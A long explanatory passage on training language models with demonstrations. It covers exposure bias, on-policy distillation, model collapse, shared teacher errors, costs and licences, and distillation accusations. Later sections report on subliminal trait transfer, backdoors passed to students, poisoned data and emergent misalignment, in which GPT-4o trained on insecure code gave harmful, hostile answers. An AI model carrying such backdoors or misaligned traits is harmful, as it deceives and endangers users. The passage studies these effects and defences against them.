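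Even when an answer's facts are familiar, SFT never has the student continue its own text, though the student must do this when it answers a user. *A Systematic Study of Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Generation* (2023) describes this mismatch between training and use, known as exposure bias, and says that one error can lead to many more.

Suppose a student has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each token of a 1,000-token answer. If it always recovers immediately, the answer will average one bad token. If it never recovers, because its training data contained no mistakes to recover from, the average is about 370. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such errors grow with the square of the length in the worst case, although the proof comes from simpler systems and is only an analogy for language models.

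Developers can reduce the mismatch by starting from the student's own answers. In their 2024 study, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 correct Mistral's answers while changing as little as possible. Mistral trained on the corrected answers scored slightly better in algebra (31.4%) than Mistral trained on answers written entirely by GPT-4, and slightly worse on GSM8K (56.2%). This suggests that when experts correct drafts, the drafts should perhaps come from the model that will train on the corrected versions.

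The student can also rewrite an expert's answer in its own style. The usual method is to show it the question and the expert's answer and ask for a new version. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* that the rewritten answer is likely for a model that has just read the expert's answer, but may still be unlikely for one that sees only the question.

They therefore trained a rewriter with reinforcement learning. A rewritten answer received a reward only if it was correct and its reasoning was sound. The reward was higher if the original student model assigned it a high probability given only the question, and higher still if it differed from other rewritten versions. Without the last condition, the rewriter might turn every solution into the same predictable template. If a rewritten answer failed the final check, they used the expert's original.

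The table shows results for two students that were already instruction-tuned before they trained on 50,000 mathematics examples. The last column shows how much of their general ability they kept.

| Student | Training answers | Mathematics | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 18.9 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Expert answers | 21.8 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordinary rewriting | 19.8 | 40.3 |
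| Llama 3.2 3B | Trained rewriter | 21.1 | 43.2 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 10.6 | 40.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Expert answers | 15.4 | 32.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Ordinary rewriting | 13.8 | 35.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Trained rewriter | 16.5 | 37.6 |

With the trained rewriter, the students kept most of their improvement in mathematics or increased it, and they forgot much less. Training the rewriter took another 50,000 examples and a round of reinforcement learning, which is a lot of extra work to prepare SFT data.

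### On-policy distillation

A more direct solution to exposure bias is to let the student write the whole answer and use the teacher only to score it. This is on-policy distillation. It trains the student to lower

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,\pi^{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)\right]$$

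At each position in the student's answer *y*, the loss compares the student's next-token probabilities with the teacher's. RLHF's KL penalty has the same form, with the SFT model in place of the teacher.

Developers often use a simpler score for each token that the student wrote:

$$A_t=\log\pi^{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Suppose the student answers the jacket question with "It now costs $32." The student gave "$32" a probability of 0.3, but the teacher gives it only 0.01. The score is about −3.4, so training makes that token less likely. If the teacher and the student give the words "It now costs" about the same probabilities, those words score about 0, and the student keeps its phrasing.

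*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) reports that this approach beat common forms of distillation in summarization, translation and arithmetic. The method also works alongside a reinforcement learning reward. According to Lambert, the developers of Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have used newer forms of distillation.

A student can even outperform a flawed teacher. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) deliberately overtrained a small Qwen3 model until its GSM8K score fell from 44.8% to 42.0%, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy reached 46.6%. It may have learned useful local corrections from the teacher without learning its worst answers. But this was one small model, and the method that worked had the teacher write short continuations of the student's text. When the teacher only compared probabilities for the next token, the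 student's score fell to 4.0%.

With several teachers, the loss becomes a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MOPD}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t}\sum_{k}w_k(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,\pi_k(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)\right]$$

Each π_k is a teacher, and the weights *w_k*(*x*) add up to 1 for each prompt. *Motif 3* trained seven specialists and sent each of the student's answers to the specialist in its subject, so that teacher had a weight of 1 and the rest had 0. The student started from the general SFT model, and this stage used no other reward.

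Combining several teachers' scores on one answer is harder. *Composing What Each Teacher Learned* (2026) reports that preferences inherited from a teacher's base model can outweigh what its specialist training added. It proposes passing on only the difference between each specialist and its own base model. This seemed to help when several teachers scored the same text, but made little difference when each update involved only one teacher. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) notes that relying on one assigned teacher doesn't test whether its guidance fits with the other teachers' skills.

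On-policy distillation still needs good demonstrations, because the teacher can only score the kinds of answers the student attempts. It often requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. Like PEAR, it also needs the teacher's probability for each token, so human experts can't be the teachers. They can still write or correct demonstrations for the SFT stage that comes first.

### When familiar examples hold a model back

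An answer's value for training depends on more than how close it is to what the student already writes. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, short solutions close to the student's own writing raised the score after SFT but led to a worse model after RLVR than a random sample did.

Both findings can be true because SFT scores mainly reflect the answers a model usually gives, while reinforcement learning can also build on good answers the model rarely gives. Suppose a student model nearly always uses method P on a type of puzzle, and P works half the time. In 2% of attempts it uses method Q, which always works. The table shows what might happen after SFT on each method.

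| SFT examples | Success rate of P | Share of attempts using Q | Score after SFT | Chance of seeing Q in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method P, which is familiar | 60% | 0.5% | 60% | 8% |
| Method Q, which is unfamiliar | 50% | 10% | 55% | 81% |

The familiar examples give better results after SFT. During reinforcement learning, however, the second student will usually find method Q and can learn to use it nearly every time, while the first will probably stay close to 60%.

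The value of an unfamiliar answer therefore depends on what makes it unfamiliar. Unusual wording is a drawback and often has no benefit, so it makes sense to rewrite it. An unfamiliar method may be the most valuable part of a demonstration if the student can carry out the steps. Gekhman's results suggest a similar middle ground for facts, since the model learned most from those it sometimes got right.

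An odd phrase and a new method both make tokens harder to predict, so high perplexity can come from either. Pass@k can help. If training on familiar answers leads the student to solve more problems on the first try but fewer in 64 tries, it may have lost useful methods.

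## What a model inherits from the models that wrote its examples

Besides methods and wording, a student model can pick up problems from its teachers. It may copy a teacher's style without its ability, give a narrower range of answers, repeat the teacher's mistakes, or acquire traits that nobody can see in the training text. Using several teachers helps with some of these problems much more than others.

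### Style without ability

In early 2023, small models trained on answers from OpenAI's models seemed to perform almost as well as the originals, at very little cost. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how similar the models really were. They fine-tuned base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

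About 70 crowd workers, who didn't know which model had written each answer, rated roughly 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers then tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Student | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After imitation on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
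| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Broad imitation made the student models worse at answering factual questions and did not improve their scores on tests of general knowledge or coding. Part of the drop may come from the format, since the students had learned to write conversational answers and the factual test is designed for answers of a few words.

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. For prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also wrote a list 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%, almost as often as ChatGPT did when it answered again. Asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the imitation model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was wrong. The crowd workers seldom had the expertise or time to notice such errors. If a reward model learned from their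 judgements, RLHF would reinforce the imitation model's confident tone.

This criticism applies less to training for a specific skill, as the last column of the table shows. Training on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test closed nearly two thirds of the gap between the larger student and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a student can learn a specific skill by imitation much more easily than it can learn a teacher's whole range of abilities.

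Later work on reasoning went in this direction. Developers chose subjects such as mathematics and code, and trained students on the teacher's worked steps as well as its final answers. They also used far more data. OpenThoughts3 has more than 60 times as many tokens as Gudibande's largest dataset. The gains show up on tests that style can't influence. Mistral 7B, for example, improved at school mathematics after training on GPT-4's solutions. The worked steps probably matter because a student can often learn each small step even when it couldn't learn to go straight to the answer.

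The 2023 warning still applies to broad chat data and to facts the student model never learned in pretraining, but it no longer holds as a general claim about what a student model can learn from a teacher model.

### Fewer kinds of answer

Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality and variety when each new model trains on the output of an earlier one. The best-known account is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) explains that rare content disappears first because generated text seldom contains it. *ForTIFAI* (2025) adds that the usual ways of sampling favour common patterns, so even a perfect model would overuse them. The next model learns from this skewed text, and its own output is more skewed.

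Suppose 90% of a teacher's answers to some request take the usual approach and 10% an unusual one, odds of 9 to 1. To get reliable answers, the developer samples at a low temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. If the choice of approach depends on a single token, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds to 81 to 1, and only 1.2% of the training answers take the unusual approach. If the student trained on these answers becomes the next teacher and the developer uses the same temperature, the share falls to about 0.015%.

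Without that skew, answers lose variety slowly. If each model gave every answer with a probability equal to its share of the training examples, the chance that two random answers differ would be multiplied on average by 1 − 1/*n* each generation, where *n* is the number of answers sampled each time. With 1,000 answers, that chance would take almost 700 generations to halve. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, likewise found that forgetting takes a long time for simple distributions when samples are large.

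Many of the alarming results also came from experiments that threw away the human data after the first generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared this with adding each generation's output to the original data. Replacing the data led towards collapse, while accumulating it prevented this across several kinds and sizes of model. Lambert associates the failures mainly with unfiltered, repetitive text from a single model, and considers synthetic data safe at scale if developers mix in human text, use varied teacher models and filter well.

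*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. This is hard to reconcile with current practice, in which models trained on millions of synthetic answers keep getting better. Checking the answers may explain some of the difference. According to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), experiments have shown that training on a verified subset can produce a much better model than training on unverified synthetic data, and sometimes a better one than training on the full human-written dataset. However, *No Model Required* (2026) cites a finding that keeping only linguistically acceptable sentences can make collapse worse.

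A single round of SFT on a teacher's answers involves far fewer generations than these experiments did. But developers repeat the process from one release to the next, as Beam's developers did when they used their own older checkpoints as teachers. Variety lost in one version is then missing from the examples used to train the next.

Several teachers would help if they gave different answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* by sampling 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. They rated how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models wasn't much lower, ranging from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs. Two Qwen models returned exactly the same motto for a self-help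 page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began phrases in an advertisement with "Elevate your iPhone with our."

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers overstate the problem. Jiang's team used answers to unrelated prompts as a reference point, and such answers naturally have little in common. When Schaeffer's team compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

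They also repeated the original study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, with 15 newer models. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, but the rest contained dozens of other comparisons. Changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. A developer who generates training data can vary the prompts in the same way, much as the Tülu 3 team did with its descriptions of people.

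Neither study compared the models with human writers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett that did, and that found models' answers on creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did.

### Mistakes that teachers share

Agreement between models, which developers often treat as a sign that an answer is right, is weaker evidence when the models make the same mistakes. Suppose three teacher models each judge whether a claim is true, and each is wrong 20% of the time. All three will be wrong together on 0.8% of claims if their errors are independent, but on 20% if they are always wrong about the same claims.

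| | Independent mistakes | Mistakes that always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 51.2% | 80% |
| Teachers disagree | 48% | 0% |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 20% |
| Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 1.5% | 20% |

Keeping only the verdicts on which all three teachers agree gives a developer very clean data if the teachers' mistakes are independent, but the second and third teachers add nothing if the mistakes always coincide.

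Real models fall in between. For two models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both are wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, 0 if they are independent and 1 if two equally accurate models always fail together. With error rates of 20%, this is 4% plus 16% times ρ.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to examine whether models from different families catch each other's mistakes. They had 15 open models judge fixed claims and used a simple classifier to read each verdict from the model's internal activations. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If each model has a 20% error rate, pairing models from different families instead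 of the same family would reduce the share of claims both get wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping both models in the same family but lowering their error rates to 15% would reduce it more, to 6.8%.

The measured benefit was even smaller. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, while pairs from different families both accepted 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. A more accurate teacher may therefore help more than a teacher from another company.

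More capable models also make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that when two models on a 71-model leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using another measure. Since developers want the strongest teachers, they will tend to choose ones that make similar mistakes.

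Adding more models helps less and less. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% that the correlations between pairs of models would predict, although this was only 17 problems. Selecting among the models' answers could not have solved any of these. An aggregator might still solve some of them, because it writes a new answer.

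A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the models that got a question wrong usually picked the same wrong option.

The models that judge which training answers to select have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The usual formula for the effective number of judges, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), gives 2.2 for nine judges when the correlation between them, ρ, is about 0.39. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

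Disagreement between models can still help a developer find answers that need checking, though answers the models agree on may also be wrong. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, found that when a second model assigned an answer a low probability, that was a better sign of error than the first model's own uncertainty. Choosing models for their differences also helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, though the reduction was under 1 per 100 questions on some of them.

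### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A reviewer can find a factual mistake by reading the demonstration, but a student can also acquire a teacher's trait from data that has no visible connection with it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers tell the teacher in a prompt that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They remove any output that contains anything but numbers and separators, and fine-tune a copy of the same model on the rest, without the prompt about cats. The student becomes much more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal.

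The effect has a mathematical explanation when teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ. On any prompt, the two models' outputs then differ by about *J*Δ, where *J* describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one small step with learning rate η changes the student's weights by

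$$\delta=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta,\qquad \Delta^{\top}\delta=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0$$

The second expression measures how far the step moves the student in the teacher's direction, and it can't be negative. Learning to predict the teacher's numbers therefore tends to bring the student closer to the teacher in general, including on questions about animals. This isn't guaranteed if the two models started from different weights.

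Only a few tokens seem to cause most of the transfer. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues removed most of it by masking the rare tokens on which teachers with different traits would have made different predictions.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is too fragile to matter much. In their experiments, it appeared only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, and in 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with a baseline of 8.9%.

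Other researchers have since transferred traits while training all the weights. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) used a stronger method of giving the teacher its trait, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used the ordinary one. The second paper also tested whether teacher and student need a common origin. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and the typical increase in those cases.

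| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

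The effect can occur when the teacher and student don't share a common origin, but it was usually very small in those cases. This is an advantage of using teachers from other families, but it conflicts with Xu and colleagues' finding that students often learn best from teachers in their own family.

There are two exceptions. With on-policy distillation, Tang and colleagues found no consistent difference between related and unrelated models. They also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose, even after researchers had filtered out explicit references to them. Most SFT data is prose, so it may pass on more than number lists do.

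A liking for cats is harmless, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students can also pick up a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The students were always weaker than the teacher.

### Narrow bad examples with broad effects

Training examples can have harmful effects without a hidden signal. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model then gave harmful advice and expressed hostile views on subjects unrelated to code, a result known as emergent misalignment. A plausible explanation is that either a general willingness to harm the user or a narrow habit of writing insecure code could produce the training examples, and fine-tuning strengthens both.

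Using teachers from several model families doesn't prevent this if some of them supply harmful answers, because the harm is in the text and any student can learn it. Pooling the answers dilutes the harmful ones. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, instead combined teachers so that no single teacher could introduce a new behaviour. They trained a separate teacher on each source of data, then had the teachers write new answers together, one token at a time. In one version, a token's score is the lowest probability that any teacher gives it.

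Suppose one of four teachers begins a medical answer with a dangerous suggestion 40% of the time and the others do so 2% of the time. Averaging their probabilities gives the dangerous start 11.5%. Taking the minimum for each start gives 2% for the dangerous one and 60% for the safe one, so the dangerous start has a probability of about 3% after rescaling.

A second version changes the original model's probabilities only where every teacher has moved them in the same direction. Narang and colleagues tried it on a dataset that combined examples of a useful classification skill with medical advice, some of it bad. The student kept the skill, with about 87% accuracy, and gave bad advice in 2.5% to 5% of its answers, even when three of the four teachers had learned from bad advice. When the researchers required only three teachers to agree, the student gave 1 bad answer out of 80 with one bad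 teacher and 36 out of 80 with three.

The method needs the teachers' token probabilities. The teachers in the experiments all started from the same base model, so the results don't cover a mixture of model families. The method also keeps any fault that all the teachers share, because it preserves what they agree on.

### What RLHF can repair afterwards

According to the formula for the ideal policy in the second section, RLHF changes the odds between two answers only if their rewards differ. If the reward model gives the same reward whether the model says its favourite animal is a cat or a dog, even perfect RLHF leaves an inherited preference for cats unchanged, because changing it would incur a KL penalty without increasing the reward.

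RLHF is therefore best at removing faults that people can see and that the policy often produces during training, such as PLLuM's unsafe answers. It is much worse at removing a backdoor, because if none of the RLHF prompts contains the trigger, the policy never produces the bad behaviour and the reward model cannot penalize it.

Mistakes that models share can go uncorrected if the model judging the answers makes them too. When Kim and colleagues used models to mark other models' answers, the judges overestimated models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would have given. Human experts, or programs that check the result, can catch these mistakes.

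RLHF is least likely to restore lost variety, and it may reduce variety further. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that models trained with RLHF give less varied answers than other models. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models matched human ratings less well when answers were similar in quality and people disagreed about them. A reward model that always scores one of two equally good answers higher will train the policy to drop the other.

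It is unclear how much of a subliminal trait would survive a normal round of RLHF. There is little direct evidence, and Narang and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

### The same faults in human data

Human demonstrations can also teach style without ability. A model trained on doctors' answers learns their confident tone whether or not it has the medical knowledge behind them, and FLAME found that a model made more false claims after training on human answers than after training on its own.

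People vary more than models do and share fewer mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. As a rough illustration, two judges who are each wrong 20% of the time would both be wrong 16.3% of the time if their errors had a correlation of 0.77, and 7.2% of the time if it were 0.2. Forecasting isn't the same as writing demonstrations, and annotators who use chatbots lose much of their independence. But agreement between two people who worked separately is probably better evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between two models.

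Annotators still share biases, especially when a developer hires them from one group. An opinion common among humanities graduates, for example, could appear throughout PLLuM's data. A small team can also leave a rare topic to one person. If one annotator wrote a dataset's only three answers about divorce, that person's views become the model's starting point on the topic.

Subliminal learning in the strict sense needs a teacher with weights similar to the student's, so human-written examples can't cause it, but they can cause unexpected generalization. Narang and colleagues describe a case in which training on a list of archaic bird names made a model behave as if it were in the nineteenth century. The researchers had at first overlooked that the names were archaic. Careless human answers, such as insecure code from a hurried contractor, could likewise affect a model's behavior well beyond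 their subject.

A person can also sabotage the data deliberately. Narang and colleagues cite earlier findings that a small number of poisoned examples can install malicious behaviour, and a contractor could add some to an otherwise excellent set of answers. PLLuM's senior reviewers would catch an openly harmful answer but might miss an innocent-looking phrase that serves as a trigger. The consensus method would also work on human answers if the developer bought data from several vendors and trained a teacher on each vendor's share. It would fail if one saboteur supplied data through enough of the vendors.

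## Costs, licences and terms of use

A model can write a demonstration for a few cents, while an expert may charge $60 or more. The gap narrows sharply if an expert has to check what the model wrote. The terms of use for many of the strongest models also forbid customers from using the models' answers to train a competing model.

### What people cost

There are no reliable public figures for how much AI companies spend on human data. *Feeding the machine*, a feature article on the data industry, gives rough estimates from investors and insiders of more than $10 billion in a year, most of it spent by about five companies. *Data Annotator Recruiting for AI Labs*, a guide on the website of the recruitment company micro1, puts the figure at roughly $1 billion a year for each major laboratory, though micro1 sells this kind of work.

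The two estimates are hard to reconcile, because five companies that accounted for most of $10 billion in spending would spend close to $2 billion each. The estimates may count different things, and some of the people who made them benefit if the market looks large. Neither estimate separates spending on demonstrations from spending on comparisons, rubrics and other expert work.

According to Sacra, which researches private companies, experts working through Mercor earn more than $85 an hour on average, and contractors receive 60% to 70% of what customers pay. An hour of work at $85 would therefore cost the customer between $121 and $142. Sacra also says Mercor pays contractors more than $2 million a day. If it paid that much every day of the year, its customers would spend over $1 billion annually.

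Preference labels are much cheaper than demonstrations. An annotator can compare two answers in minutes but may need an hour to write a good one. Lambert puts the price of one preference label at $1 to over $10 from a human and less than $0.01 from a model.

The lower price of comparisons helps explain how Meta could afford 1.4 million of them for Llama 2. At Lambert's prices of roughly $1 to $10 each, they would have cost about $1.4 million to $14 million. The project's 27,540 demonstrations would have cost about $1.7 million at $60 each. Meta hasn't published what it actually paid.

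### The cost of one accepted demonstration

Suppose an expert who costs $60 an hour spends 45 minutes writing an answer, and a second expert at the same rate spends 15 minutes reviewing it. The demonstration would cost $60. Harder work costs far more. At the same rate, a GDPval task, which took about seven hours on average, would cost about $420 before review.

This estimate assumes that the model costs $15 per million output tokens, Anthropic's 2025 list price for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 cost $10 that year, and Claude Opus 4.1 cost $75. Generating five answers of 1,000 tokens each to a prompt costs $0.075. If only one prompt in three yields a usable answer, each accepted demonstration costs $0.225. A demonstration from the expert costs about 270 times as much.

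Even if the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer each time, an accepted demonstration costs $2.25, which is still about 27 times cheaper.

If an expert spends 15 minutes checking each accepted answer, the cost per answer rises by $15 to about $15.23, and the saving falls from about 270-fold to about 4-fold. The table repeats the calculation at $130 an hour, near the middle of the range implied by Sacra's figures.

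| Who writes and who checks | Cost at $60 an hour | Cost at $130 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| An expert writes and another reviews | $60.00 | $130.00 |
| A model writes and a program checks | $0.23 | $0.23 |
| A model writes, a program rejects failures, and an expert checks the rest | $15.23 | $32.73 |
| A model writes and an expert checks one answer for every prompt | $45.23 | $97.73 |

The last row shows that the model's advantage depends on who rejects the bad answers. If no program or judge model can do so reliably, the expert has to check an answer to each of three prompts to get one usable demonstration, and the advantage falls to about 1.3-fold.

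The expert's hourly rate barely affects the saving when an expert checks every accepted answer. Let *w* be the hourly rate, *a* the hours spent writing, *c* the hours spent checking and *m* the cost of generating an accepted answer. Then

$$\text{saving}=\frac{w(a+c)}{m+wc}\approx\frac{a+c}{c}$$

The approximation holds when the model's cost, *m*, is much smaller than the cost of checking, *wc*. With 45 minutes of writing and 15 of checking, the saving is about 4-fold at either rate. A free model would lower the $15.23 cost only to $15, while cutting the check to 5 minutes would lower it to $5.23.

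Experts take longer if they correct drafts as well as check them. Another 15 minutes of editing would raise the cost to $30.23 and halve the saving again.

### Where programs can check

Programs can check answers in subjects such as mathematics and code. People often have to write the tests or solutions that the programs check against, but they can reuse them for any number of answers. This makes it affordable to build datasets larger than anyone would commission by hand. The 4.2 million programming solutions in NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 dataset would have cost $252 million at $60 each, or about $945,000 at $0.225 each.

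Checking examples with a program is cheap, but it covers only the qualities a program can measure. A coding agent's solution, for example, can pass every test and still be hard to maintain. For other qualities, a developer can use a judge model with a rubric and have experts check a sample of the accepted answers.

If experts check 5% of 100,000 model-written answers, the cost averages $0.975 per answer, about one-sixtieth of the cost of human writing. A fault in 1% of the answers would appear in about 50 of the 5,000 that the experts read, so they would almost certainly notice it. But if only ten answers contained dangerous medical advice, there would be a 60% chance that the sample included none of them. Because spot checks can miss rare faults, developers should still pay for full checks where a single bad answer could do serious harm.

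### Providers' terms of use

Companies that sell access to proprietary models usually let customers use the outputs as they like, with some exceptions. In 2025, the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all barred customers from using their services to develop competing models, an exception that matters a great deal for SFT.

It isn't always clear which models count as competing with the provider's. A company that trains a small model to sort its own e-mail is less likely to breach the terms than one that trains a general assistant and sells it. The terms can affect academic work too. Stanford researchers prohibited commercial use of Alpaca when they released it in 2023, partly because the answers in its training data came from GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's terms forbade using them to develop competing models.

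The limits on training with model-generated text come mainly from contracts. In the United States, text written entirely by a model generally has no copyright, so a provider's clearest claim is against the customer who accepted its terms. Someone who downloads a public dataset may never have accepted them, so the legal status of many public datasets is uncertain. Lambert describes training open models on answers from closed ones as common practice.

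A developer can also break these terms without knowing it. If an annotator secretly pastes in a chatbot's answer, the developer pays the rate for human writing but gets text that it may have agreed not to train on.

### Licences of open models

A developer can run its own copy of an open-weight model, subject to the model's licence. Two widely used licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, don't restrict training on a model's answers. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025 and expressly allowed distillation. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3 models came out under Apache 2.0 later that year.

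Meta's licence for Llama 3 prohibited using the model's answers to improve other language models. Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 in 2024, but anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama 3.1's answers must start the model's name with "Llama." Under Google's terms for Gemma 2, a model trained on Gemma's answers to perform like Gemma counted as a derivative, so Google's restrictions on use also applied to it.

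A developer who combines teachers therefore takes on the conditions of each one. With pooled answers, the developer can later remove one teacher's answers if it recorded which teacher produced each one. This is much harder with an aggregator, because a single answer may contain material from four models. The developer would have to regenerate the whole dataset without that teacher.

NVIDIA named only open-weight models as teachers for the four Nemotron 3 Ultra tasks described earlier, and licensing may be one reason. NVIDIA sells products to many AI companies and would gain little from a dispute over a closed model.

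### Anthropic's accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and said the companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions.

Four months later, Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to US senators, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives a higher figure that Anthropic published in September. An exchange here is one request and its answer.

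| Anthropic's statement | Company accused | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million, April to June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together.

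Some of the alleged requests would have produced SFT data directly. Anthropic says that DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them. Others served later stages of training. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against rubrics, and Anthropic says that companies also collected tasks for reinforcement learning.

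Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, information attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders can't easily check its internal records.

The number of exchanges with Claude doesn't measure how much a model learned from them. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges would make a dataset about three times the size of Alpaca. That is small by current standards, but a small dataset of hard problems can still be valuable.

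The price would have been a weak deterrent. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges had produced 1,000 tokens at $15 per million, the answers would have cost about $195,000. Coding agents also send long inputs, so the real bill would probably have been higher, but it would still have been far below the cost of comparable human work. Providers that want to stop this have to rely on their terms of use and on finding and closing the accounts responsible.

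Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that laboratories routinely use it on their own models. It objects to competitors taking its models' abilities without permission and hiding their identities to do so. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

### The US government's claims and the replies

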